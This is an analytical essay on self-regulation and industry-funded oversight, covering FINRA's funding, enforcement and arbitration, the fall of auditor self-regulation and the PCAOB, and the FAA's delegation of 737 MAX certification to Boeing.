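FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) projects operating revenue of $1,623.4 million. Regulatory fees supply $1,089.2 million of this, or 67 percent. These fees depend mainly on each firm's revenue, trading and number of registered staff. User fees for services such as registration, examinations and arbitration bring in another $420.3 million. The remaining $113.9 million comes from contracts, mostly to police markets run by exchanges such as Nasdaq.

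The charge on revenue, called the gross income assessment, works like an income tax with brackets. The SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of a Proposed Rule Change* (2024) gives the rates for 2026, from which one can work out what two firms would owe:

| Part of the firm's annual revenue | Rate in 2026 | Firm with $50 million | Firm with $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | Flat $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
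| $1 million to $25 million | 0.1827% | $43,848 | $43,848 |
| $25 million to $50 million | 0.3909% | $97,725 | $97,725 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 0.0779% | | $38,950 |
| $100 million to $5 billion | 0.0549% | | $2,690,100 |
| $5 billion to $25 billion | 0.0597% | | $11,940,000 |
| Above $25 billion | 0.1286% | | $6,430,000 |
| Total | | $142,773 | $21,241,823 |

The smaller firm pays 0.29 percent of its revenue and the larger one 0.07 percent. This difference doesn't prove that FINRA favours large firms, because examining a firm has some fixed costs, and large firms also pay the other fees.

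A single firm must pay the assessment, but brokers as a group have more influence because FINRA's board sets the fees. In March 2024 the board unanimously approved increases that should bring in an extra $450 million a year by 2029. FINRA changed the plan several times after comments from industry governors and member committees, and postponed more than 90 percent of the increase until 2026 or later. Such fee changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, although the SEC can suspend them afterwards.

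Fines could create the opposite bias, since a regulator that depends on fines has a reason to find violations. FINRA excludes fines from its operating budget, sets no target for them and doesn't consider them when setting staff pay. The board or its finance committee must approve each use of fine money. The money may go toward technology and other one-off projects, education and training, work required by new laws, or refilling the reserves if they fall too low. The reserves originally came from FINRA's sale of the Nasdaq stock market, and the board wants them to cover at least a year of spending.

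### Why members might want strict enforcement

An organization of brokers seems to have good reason to go easy on its members. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) built a model in which this is true until the government threatens to step in. Van Koten and Ortmann (2014) based a laboratory experiment on that model in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*.

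An adviser invests a client's money. The investment returns 200 or 20 with equal probability, and only the adviser sees which. If it returns 200, the adviser could report 20 and keep the other 180. The client can discourage this by promising a success fee whenever the adviser reports 200. The self-regulatory organization can also investigate some reports of 20 and take everything from an adviser who lied.

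The more often the organization investigates, the smaller the fee a client has to offer to keep the adviser honest. With the risk aversion that Van Koten and Ortmann assumed, the smallest such fee is 180 × (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the share of low reports that the organization investigates. Without investigations, the fee is 180, the whole gain. Advisers therefore profit from weak enforcement even if none of them cheats, because clients have to pay more for honesty.

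But brokers don't want enforcement to disappear, because clients would put their money elsewhere. Suppose the value of clients' alternatives is spread evenly from 5 to 105. An organization that cares only about its members then does best by investigating 37 percent of low reports.

The model then adds a government that cares only about clients. Each government investigation costs 40, compared with 20 for the organization's, and clients pay for both. Acting alone, the government would investigate 89 percent of low reports. If the organization investigates fewer than that, the government makes up the difference at the higher cost, which drives some clients away. The members do better if their organization investigates the full 89 percent itself, in which case the government investigates none.

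| | No investigations | Organization left alone | Organization under government threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low reports investigated | 0% | 37% | 89% |
| Success fee | 180 | 72 | 2 |
| Client's average return, after costs | 20 | 70 | 100 |
| Clients who invest | 15% | 65% | 95% |

If the model is right, the threat of government action may lead the brokers' own organization to investigate them, even if the government rarely does so itself. The threat has to be believable, and Congress showed that it can be when it ended the accounting profession's self-regulation in 2002.

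In Van Koten and Ortmann's experiment, participants played the organization and the government, and their choices matched the predictions. The experiment assumed that clients and advisers would respond as the theory says, so it tested only part of the model. It also can't show whether FINRA, whose board has a public majority, tries to maximize its members' welfare.

The result also depends on the government seeing how strict the organization is before deciding what to do. Van Koten (2018), in *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, instead assumed that the government learns this only afterwards, which gives the organization a reason to announce strict enforcement and then do less. In equilibrium, the organization does no investigating and leaves everything to the government, at the higher cost. A fairly modest remedy is to have someone check that the organization does what it announced and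 penalize it if it doesn't. The SEC's examinations of FINRA could serve this purpose, if they are thorough enough.

*Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007), a later paper by the same theorists, is less encouraging. In its model, an organization's investigations can replace the loss of reputation that would otherwise punish a dishonest agent, and can leave clients worse off.

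### Brokers who offend again

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) assembled the records of about 1.2 million advisers registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. They counted criminal and regulatory offences and customer disputes resolved in the customer's favour as misconduct, but not unproven complaints. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. The gap remained when they compared advisers at the same firm, in the same place and at the same time.

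About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those found new ones in the industry within a year, often at firms that employed more people with similar records. At some large firms, more than one adviser in seven had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors.

FINRA can bar people from the industry, so it must be partly responsible for the number of repeat offenders. But these figures are weak evidence about the effect of its funding. Egan and colleagues found the same patterns among investment advisers registered with the SEC, which brokers neither govern nor fund through membership fees. The comparison is imperfect because 84 percent of SEC-registered advisers were also registered with FINRA, but it gives no reason to think that a government regulator would have removed the offenders.

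### Erasing complaints

Customers can look up a broker's record in BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database. A broker can ask an arbitrator to remove a complaint, a process called expungement. To grant the request, the arbitrator must find that the complaint is factually impossible, clearly erroneous or false, or that the broker was not involved. According to FINRA's *Expungement Discussion Paper* (2022), the SEC approved these standards on the understanding that expungement would be an extraordinary remedy.

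*Deleting misconduct* (Honigsberg and Jacob 2021) identified 6,660 expungement requests between 2007 and 2016, covering about 12 percent of the misconduct allegations that customers and firms reported. Arbitrators granted 84 percent of the requests they decided on the merits. Brokers who had won an expungement were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. That would be surprising if the approval rate were high because brokers contested only the weakest complaints, and most of the deleted complaints were false.

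Arbitrators are assigned at random, and some grant more requests to clear a broker's record than others, so Honigsberg and Jacob could also compare similar brokers. Those whose requests were granted were more likely to reoffend than those whose requests were refused. Perhaps a clean record makes it easier to find new victims, or a refusal makes a broker more careful. Either way, granting the request harms later customers.

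Expungements, which erase customer complaints from brokers' records, grew quickly after 2015. Welsch's *Investor Complaints Are Being Erased From Advisor Records* reports that arbitrators granted 59 in 2015 and 545 in 2018, according to a count by the Public Investors Advocate Bar Association, whose members represent investors. Customers who had already settled had little reason to turn up and oppose the request, so arbitrators often heard only the broker's side.

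New FINRA rules took effect in October 2023. When a broker files a separate request to delete a customer's complaint, three arbitrators drawn at random from a specially trained group now decide it, and they must be unanimous. The parties can no longer strike or rank the arbitrators. State regulators may take part, and brokers face deadlines for applying. The study by Honigsberg and Jacob ends seven years before these changes, so it can't show whether they worked. The SEC approved both the old system and the new one, and brokers fund FINRA under both.

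### How firms pick friendlier arbitrators

Brokerage contracts almost always require customers to take disputes to FINRA arbitration instead of court. FINRA draws up a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes some of the names. If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, the firm would strike those who favour customers, the customer would strike those who favour firms, and someone in the middle would get the case.

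Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, examined roughly 5,000 disputes from 1998 to 2019 and found that industry-friendly arbitrators were 50 percent more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones. Brokerage firms arbitrate often and reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike, while most customers arbitrate only once. The firms' advantage grew with experience and shrank when the customer hired a lawyer who specialized in arbitration.

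An arbitrator who is one standard deviation more industry-friendly awards 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

Arbitrators also earn money only when the parties choose them. Because firms notice an arbitrator's record and customers mostly don't, even an arbitrator with no initial bias has a reason to lean towards firms. Egan and colleagues estimate that choosing arbitrators without either side's input would raise the average award by $60,000. About 60 percent of the difference comes from firms' skill at striking names, which a well-informed customer can overcome. The other 40 percent would remain because the whole pool leans towards industry.

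The $60,000 estimate comes from a model fitted to the data, so it is less certain than the 50 percent difference in selection, which is quite convincing because FINRA's lists are random. The model also implies that some well-meant reforms would backfire. Doubling arbitrators' pay would cut awards by an average of $45,000, because arbitrators would have more to gain from pleasing firms. Letting each side strike more names would also hurt customers.

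This bias has the same source as rating shopping, the power to choose one's judge, and little to do with brokers' payments to FINRA.

### Large firms and small firms

If the largest payers had bought leniency, FINRA should punish them less than small firms for similar offences. The clearest figures comparing large and small firms cover the SEC's cases, not FINRA's. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, studied SEC cases against brokers in several years between 1998 and 2007. In administrative proceedings, 25 percent of defendants from small firms received permanent bans from the industry, compared with 5 percent of those from large firms. Fines were similar. Large firms fared better even though they had no seats on the SEC's board and no control over its fees, perhaps because they had better lawyers or their employees committed less blatant offences.

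InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* describes an analysis by the law firm CSG Law, which claimed that FINRA's formal actions against small firms rose by 90 percent between 2020 and 2025. FINRA objected that the increase was far smaller. Even an agreed count wouldn't show whether FINRA is lenient without data on how often each kind of firm breaks the rules.

In 2022 FINRA revised its penalty guidelines to set separate fine ranges for small and large firms, with no upper limit for large ones, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra sanctions reform means larger firms could see tougher penalties*. One would not expect this from a regulator that large firms control, although the revision partly codified the settlements FINRA was already seeking.

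The CSG Law analysis also found that FINRA filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, a drop of about 23 percent. FINRA wasn't short of money. It cut its budgeted workforce from 4,382 to 3,812 for 2026 while expecting to add $165 million to its reserves, and in March 2026 it returned $100 million of the previous year's fees to members. It attributes the job cuts to a reorganization meant to improve efficiency, and its principles call for it to break even. A board with no industry governors might have spent some of that surplus on enforcement. DeMarzo and colleagues' theory would also predict fewer cases if members had come to expect less oversight from the SEC, but one year of data isn't enough to distinguish these explanations from a fall in misconduct.

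### Too close to industry, or answerable to nobody?

Investor advocates point to the arbitration results, the deleted complaints and the industry's board seats as signs that brokers control their regulator. Many brokers and free-market critics have nearly the opposite complaint. In a 2015 paper for the Mercatus Center, Hester Peirce, who became an SEC commissioner in 2018, argued that FINRA was no longer a self-regulator. She said brokers had lost control of the board, yet FINRA remained free of many of the constraints on a government agency, such as annual appropriations by Congress and the Freedom of Information Act.

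The two complaints are compatible, because FINRA can be lenient where firms have an informational advantage, as in arbitration, and still be high-handed towards a small broker that can't afford a long disciplinary case. But they lead to different reforms, since giving brokers more seats would address Peirce's objection and strengthen the investor advocates' complaint.

The courts have partly sided with Peirce. In 2023 FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, through a fast-track hearing. Alpine argued that FINRA, a private body, was exercising government power without enough government control. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but it declined to stop the hearing. The Supreme Court refused to take Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left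 the larger constitutional questions open.

The ruling makes it harder for FINRA to remove a firm quickly, which could hurt that firm's customers. It also involves the SEC earlier in the most severe decisions, and van Koten's model suggests that self-regulation needs this kind of supervision. If later rulings required the same review for every fine or suspension, FINRA would lose much of the speed that justifies having a private regulator.

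### Reactors and chemical plants

Two other industries formed their own overseers after disasters. American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO's teams, which include engineers borrowed from other operators, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

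*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how far this peer pressure could go. INPO criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the owner's board of directors, and the company's top executives left. INPO had found the problem first, but its warnings had much more effect after the government acted.

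The US chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but for more than a decade no outsider had to check that they did, and they faced little penalty for breaking the codes. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were reducing their toxic emissions more slowly than other chemical firms. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later found that membership raised toxic pollution but reduced accidents. Members may have had other reasons to prevent accidents, which are costly to the plant's owner and hard to hide.

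FINRA has the formal powers that Responsible Care lacked, including compulsory membership and the right to fine and expel members. But it lacks INPO's strongest advantage, which is that each nuclear operator has a large stake in its competitors' safety because another serious reactor accident could close every operator's plants. Dishonest brokers mostly harm their own customers, and honest firms lose little if FINRA is slow to catch them.

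## Why did American auditors lose the right to regulate themselves?

Between 1977 and 2002, the firms that audited American public companies reviewed one another, much as nuclear operators do through INPO. An auditor is paid by a company to examine its accounts and give investors an opinion on whether they fairly present its finances. The audit firms funded the board that oversaw them, and in 2000 they refused to pay for one of its investigations.

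### A system built to avoid a law

The Senate held hearings in 1977, after the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt and companies were found to have hidden foreign bribes from their auditors. The auditing profession set up its own regulatory program to keep Congress from stepping in. Charles Bowsher, the last chairman of the Public Oversight Board (POB), described the program to the Senate in March 2002 as an alternative to legislation. The profession's trade association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), ran it.

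Firms that audited public companies joined a section of the AICPA. By the end of self-regulation, it had about 1,200 member firms auditing some 17,000 companies, according to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002). Every three years, each firm hired another to review its quality controls, a process called peer review. Committees of accountants looked into alleged audit failures and disciplined individuals. The Board's five members monitored all of this on the public's behalf.

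Peer reviewers skipped any audit that was under investigation or in litigation, so they missed the ones most likely to be bad. The disciplinary committees couldn't compel anyone to testify, and they postponed cases, often for years, until related lawsuits ended. The POB could set its own budget and appoint its own members, powers it described in its annual report as a guarantee of independence. But its money came from the firms' dues, and the AICPA insisted on capping it, initially at $5.2 million a year, in the charter they agreed to in 2001.

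### The firms stop paying

Auditors must follow independence rules, such as a ban on owning shares in companies they audit. In December 1999 the SEC's chief accountant asked the POB to check whether firms were complying. Two weeks after the board agreed, the SEC announced that an internal investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers had found more than 8,000 violations.

On May 3, 2000, the AICPA section told the POB that it would not pay for the reviews, and the work stopped. In June, the five largest firms agreed with the SEC that the POB could do more limited reviews instead. The POB asked the firms for documents in July 2001, still hadn't received them by mid-January 2002, and never completed the reviews.

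In this case, the firms being overseen withheld money for a particular inquiry and the inquiry ended, whereas most evidence about funding and bias is statistical. The episode also fits DeMarzo and colleagues' theory that an industry's own overseer is strict only while the government might step in. Congress was threatening to act in 1977, but by August 2000, according to Bowsher, neither the POB nor a panel that had just reviewed the system thought Congress was likely to pass a law creating a regulator.

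On January 17, 2002, after Enron's collapse, SEC chairman Harvey Pitt proposed a new oversight body, which he had discussed with the AICPA and the large firms but not with the POB. Three days later the POB voted unanimously to dissolve itself. Its resolution set a deadline of March 31, but it closed on May 1. Pitt argued that the profession's money had compromised the board's objectivity, according to *CFO* magazine. Bowsher contended that Pitt's plan would give the industry even more influence, as the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Chief Pushes Accounting Agenda* (2002) reported.

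### What Enron proves about Andersen

Enron, an energy trader, announced in November 2001 that it would correct its accounts back to 1997, and it went bankrupt the next month. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest audit firms, had approved those accounts every year. At the time of the announcement, Deloitte & Touche was finishing a peer review of Andersen. It extended the review in response but still gave Andersen a clean opinion. The peer review program's rules barred Deloitte from examining the Enron audit itself.

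Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Many people concluded that Andersen had approved bad accounts to protect its consulting income, although the $52 million was only about 0.6 percent of its worldwide revenue and the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing Enron. The partner in charge of the audit had different incentives, because his career depended on keeping Enron as a client.

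Andersen's internal records are better evidence than the size of the fees. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. A summary of the meeting noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year. The next month, Andersen removed Carl Bass, an accounting specialist who had objected to some of Enron's methods, from Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Enron's power to choose its auditor had helped it get rid of a critic. Consulting fees were not necessarily to blame, since an auditor earning the whole $52 million from the audit would have had the same reason to give in.

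In June 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions. Neither the jury nor the Court ruled on whether Andersen's fees had biased its audits.

### What Congress changed and what it left alone

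The House passed a fairly mild reform bill in April 2002. In June WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen also audited, admitted that it had misreported $3.8 billion of expenses. A month later Congress passed the much stricter Sarbanes-Oxley Act almost unanimously.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms must register with the board to audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years, and it can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. The SEC appoints the board's five members, two of whom must be current or former certified public accountants.

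Listed companies fund the PCAOB through a mandatory levy, the accounting support fee, which depends on their market value. Brokerage firms have also contributed since Congress extended the PCAOB's powers to their auditors in 2010. Of the $306.0 million fee for 2026, companies owe $280.3 million and brokers $25.7 million, according to the SEC (2026). The POB had recommended a levy on public companies in its final months, so that the profession could never again withhold the money. The PCAOB can't keep the fines it collects, which pay for scholarships for accounting students.

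The act also bars a firm from selling certain services to companies it audits, including bookkeeping, the design of financial computer systems, valuations and internal audit. The firm may still sell tax advice to a company it audits if the company's audit committee, a group of outside directors, approves. It can sell any of these services to companies it doesn't audit.

| | Before 2002 | Under the act |
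|---|---|---|
| Who inspects an audit firm | Another audit firm, which it hires | The PCAOB's staff |
| Who pays the oversight board | Audit firms, through dues | Listed companies and brokers, through a levy |
| Who appoints the board | The board itself | The SEC |
| Can the overseer demand evidence? | No, it relies on cooperation | Yes, from registered firms |
| Who hires and pays the auditor | The audited company | The audited company, through its audit committee |

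The last row barely changed. The audit committee now hires the auditor, which takes the decision away from the executives who prepare the accounts. But its members are directors of the same company, they often rely on those executives for advice, and they may not welcome an auditor who finds embarrassing errors. The POB wanted companies to change audit firms every seven years. Congress required only that the partner in charge change every five, so a firm can still keep a client indefinitely. In 2011 the PCAOB suggested making companies rotate audit firms, but it dropped the idea after the House voted to forbid it.

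### Was peer review worthless?

Critics called peer review "back-scratching", and the clean opinion Andersen received seemed to prove them right. In *The credibility of self-regulation*, Hilary and Lennox (2005) tested whether the reviews contained any useful information by counting each firm's clients before and after about 1,000 reviews issued between 1997 and 2003. Firms gained clients after a clean opinion and lost them after a critical one.

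Companies therefore seem to have treated the opinions as informative. The result mostly concerns small audit firms, because there were few large ones, and it can't show how many bad audits the reviewers missed. A system could warn companies about a weak local firm and still be unable to discipline one of the five largest firms.

Lennox and Pittman (2010) applied a similar test to the PCAOB in *Auditing the auditors* and found that its inspection reports had no such effect on firms' market shares. The likely reasons are that the reports list faults in a sample of audits without the overall opinion that a peer review gave, and that the act keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. Investors could therefore learn less about an audit firm's quality after the reform than before it, even if the inspectors knew more.

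### Did inspections improve audits?

An inspection can improve an audit even if no client reads the report. DeFond and Lennox's *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies between 2001 and 2008. The firms that left had worse records than those that stayed. Their former clients' new auditors were more likely to issue a going-concern warning, which tells investors that a company may not survive the next year. Some of the improvement thus came from driving out weak auditors. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) changed many things at once, and small firms may have left because of its other costs.

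Their second study, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), compares each audit firm with itself over time. Auditors of large companies must also judge whether the company has adequate controls against errors in its accounts. After inspectors found more faults in a firm's work on these controls, the firm reported inadequate controls at more of its clients, relative to other firms in the same year. It also charged higher fees, which is consistent with doing more work.

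The additional clients that auditors failed included companies whose accounts did contain errors. This suggests that the auditors had become more accurate as well as stricter, and were not failing more clients only to protect themselves from inspectors.

In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) comes closest to isolating the effect of inspections. Foreign companies listed in the United States must use registered auditors, wherever those auditors are based. Some governments, including China's, refused for years to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory. Lamoreaux could therefore compare foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't, under the same American law.

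Before inspections began, auditors in countries that let inspectors in and auditors in countries that kept them out gave similar audits. Afterwards, the auditors open to inspection more often issued going-concern warnings and reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries that kept inspectors out may have differed in other ways that changed over the same years, but this is still good evidence that inspection makes auditors stricter.

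These studies suggest that outside inspection can offset some of the pressure on an auditor whose client can replace it. They don't show how much pressure remains, because clients chose and paid every auditor studied. None of them tests the effect of the PCAOB's funding source.

### Did consulting fees corrupt audits?

From 2001, companies had to disclose what they paid their auditors for other services, which let researchers test the suspicion that Enron had aroused. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) studied more than 3,000 companies and found that those buying relatively more non-audit services from their auditors were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' profit forecasts. These companies also made larger discretionary adjustments to profit. Both patterns can be signs of manipulated accounts.

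Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) reworked this kind of analysis and found that the result depended on how they measured the adjustments. A fast-growing company may make large adjustments honestly and also need a lot of consulting. When they accounted better for companies' performance, most of the link disappeared.

Other researchers looked for leniency in auditors' decisions. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) examined more than 1,100 companies in financial distress and found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less willing to issue a going-concern warning. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that didn't, and found no consistent link with fees for computer systems or internal audit, which Congress had just banned. Corrections were less common among companies that bought tax services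 from their auditor, perhaps because the work taught the auditor more about the client, and more common among those that bought services in an unspecified "other" category.

The evidence for the consulting ban is therefore weaker than its popularity suggests. The ban may still be sensible, because consulting gives a client an easy way to reward or punish its auditor. Baghai and Becker also found a clearer link between consulting and leniency among Indian rating agencies.

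### Stealing the inspection list

In 2015 KPMG, one of the four large firms left after Andersen's collapse, was doing badly in PCAOB inspections. It hired a PCAOB employee, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection that year. Another PCAOB employee, who hoped for a job at KPMG, passed on more lists in 2016 and 2017. Partners used the information to review some of the audits and improve the paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating by its staff on training exams.

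The leak shows that a large firm feared inspections enough to take a serious legal risk, which suggests they were more than a formality. It also shows that an overseer that doesn't depend on a firm's money can still be vulnerable through its staff. The leak is also a reason to treat inspection results with caution, since a firm that knows which audits inspectors will open can lower its failure rate without improving the others.

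### Who controls the PCAOB now?

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in that kind of bill.

The SEC has been able to dismiss the board's members at will since 2010, when the Supreme Court struck down the limits on removing them. In July 2025 the chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*. Audit firms had objected to her proposals to give them a greater duty to detect fraud and illegal acts. Such removals have happened under both parties. The SEC also dismissed a chairman in 2021, a few months after President Biden took office.

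Demetrios Logothetis, whom the SEC (2026) named chairman in January, spent forty years at Ernst & Young, another of the four large firms. He retired in 2019, which satisfies the act's rule that a chairman who is an accountant must have been out of practice for five years. His career is a fair reason to watch his decisions, but it doesn't predict them. Bowsher had been a partner at Andersen for ten years before he led the POB.

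The SEC also approves the budget. It accepted $362.1 million for 2026, a cut of 9.4 percent that roughly halved board members' pay. The board has approved $350 million for 2027 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), but the SEC has not yet done so. Before these cuts, the budget had grown by about 40 percent between 2022 and 2025, according to the law firm King & Spalding's account of remarks by Christina Ho, a departing board member. On that figure, the 2027 budget would still be about 23 percent above its 2022 level, before inflation. Another member, Kara Stein, worried about keeping skilled staff.

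These cuts differ from the one in 2000 because the audit firms can't withhold the levy and no particular inquiry lost its funding. But Atkins justified the new budget partly by calling the levy a tax on public companies and warning of excessive burdens on business. The levy does little to protect the PCAOB from officials who share the audit firms' view that it has been too demanding.

Changes to the inspections could matter more than the budget. Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate more on firms' quality control systems and less on individual audits, as Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*. One flaw in a system can spoil hundreds of audits, so this approach might let fewer inspectors find more problems. However, peer review also concentrated on these systems, and Andersen passed peer review. The board has proposed to drop a 2024 requirement that the largest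 firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their systems, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August the board announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises the suspicion that inspectors are under pressure to overlook failings at the largest firms. The suspicion is informed, but inspection results alone can't confirm it, because the share of audits with serious faults would fall whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. One way to tell would be to have a second team inspect a sample of the same audits without knowing the first results.

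The PCAOB keeps its legal powers for now, but it may use them less. On September 30, 2026, a federal court in Washington rejected two anonymous auditors' challenge to its disciplinary proceedings (Plotnick, 2026, *The Future Of PCAOB Enforcement After Post-Jarkesy Win*). In March, the SEC began hiring for its own group to investigate auditors. *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), an article by lawyers in the National Law Review, describes this as a possible sign that the SEC will replace the PCAOB as the main enforcer.

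The SEC has one practical advantage as an enforcer, which is that it doesn't have to keep its cases confidential until they end. The PCAOB does, and this gives firms a reason to drag cases out. But the SEC brought only 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2026, the fewest since 1991, according to *US SEC enforcement activity plunges two years into Trump administration*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Cases against auditors would also move from a body with its own levy to an agency whose budget Congress sets each year.

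## What happens when a manufacturer's employees certify its products?

In American aviation, many of the people who decide whether a new airliner meets the safety rules work for the company that built it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows this under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, which it started in 2009.

An authorized company sets up a unit of its own employees, called unit members. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* explains that Boeing pays the members of its unit, but they legally represent the FAA in their certification work. The FAA is supposed to check that they have enough authority and time to do this work without pressure from the rest of the company.

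To get a design approved, a manufacturer must show that it meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Delegation lets the company's employees do both. A Boeing engineer might test a part and write up the result, and a unit member would then decide, for the FAA, whether the result shows that the part meets the rules. The FAA chooses which findings to delegate and makes the final decision on the design, which it records in a type certificate. Unit members can also inspect planes and decide what to do about parts that don't match the approved design. When the FAA allows it, they issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished plane needs before delivery.

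Sometimes the same employee works on a test for both the manufacturer and the regulator. Richard Kucera, an engineer at GE Aviation, told Senate staff that he had to prepare engines for tests and also conduct those tests for the FAA. His account appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote.

### Why the FAA delegates

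The FAA has far too few engineers to do all the certification work itself. View from the Wing roughly estimates that the agency has 400 certification engineers and that Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers. Between 2013 and 2017, the FAA issued 4,173 supplemental type certificates, which approve modifications to existing designs, on top of its work on new aircraft. The manufacturer's engineers also know the design better than any outsider could without years of study.

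Defenders of delegation point to aviation's safety record. After the 737 MAX crashes, the transportation secretary appointed a committee to review aircraft certification. Its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) found the system effective and noted that deaths on US airlines had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal 1996 to 0.6 in fiscal 2019.

Comparing these two years exaggerates the improvement. Fiscal 1996 included three major crashes. Both 737 MAX crashes happened in fiscal 2019, but the figures exclude the 346 people who died in them because they were on foreign airlines. Flying did become much safer, and the FAA delegated work throughout. But for more than half of that period the ODA program didn't exist, and the FAA relied more on individual engineers whose work it supervised directly. The safety record is therefore better evidence for delegating to individuals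 than for delegating to a company's own unit.

### How MCAS got through certification

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967 and treated the MAX as a new version of the same plane, so it reviewed only the changes and whatever they affected. The MAX's larger engines made it unstable in some situations. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, explains that MCAS relied on one sensor to measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air, although the plane had two.

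*Investigation Shows Early Deception by Boeing on 737 Max*, by the aviation journalist Negroni, reports that as early as 2013 Boeing was playing down how new MCAS was to avoid closer scrutiny. Boeing and the FAA divided the certification work into 93 plans. The FAA, relying heavily on information from Boeing, initially delegated 35 of them to Boeing's unit and kept 58. The split changed over the five years of certification, and The New York Times reported in 2019 that the FAA eventually left the approval of MCAS to Boeing.

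Boeing originally intended MCAS for extreme maneuvers. During development, it extended the software to lower speeds in normal flight and significantly increased its power to push the nose down. Boeing did not submit certification documents on these changes to the FAA, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

FAA pilots who tested the plane in the summer of 2016 knew that MCAS now worked at lower speeds, and Boeing mentioned the change in briefings to other FAA staff but minimized its significance (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA's certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots would need told investigators that they hadn't known about the change, according to Courthouse News. The FAA certified the plane on March 8, 2017.

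On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. The plane had the same problem the day before, but an extra pilot in the cockpit recognized it and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer.

The FAA began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS in January 2019. Its staff wrote a report concluding that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the software from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing that report on March 10, when another faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight and 157 people died.

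### Was delegation to blame?

Some of the failures would have happened without any delegation. The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes from earlier models, and Boeing did not list MCAS as one. Boeing's safety assessment also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. The FAA's own staff decided on pilot training without knowing how MCAS had changed, and replacing every unit member with a federal engineer would not have given them that information.

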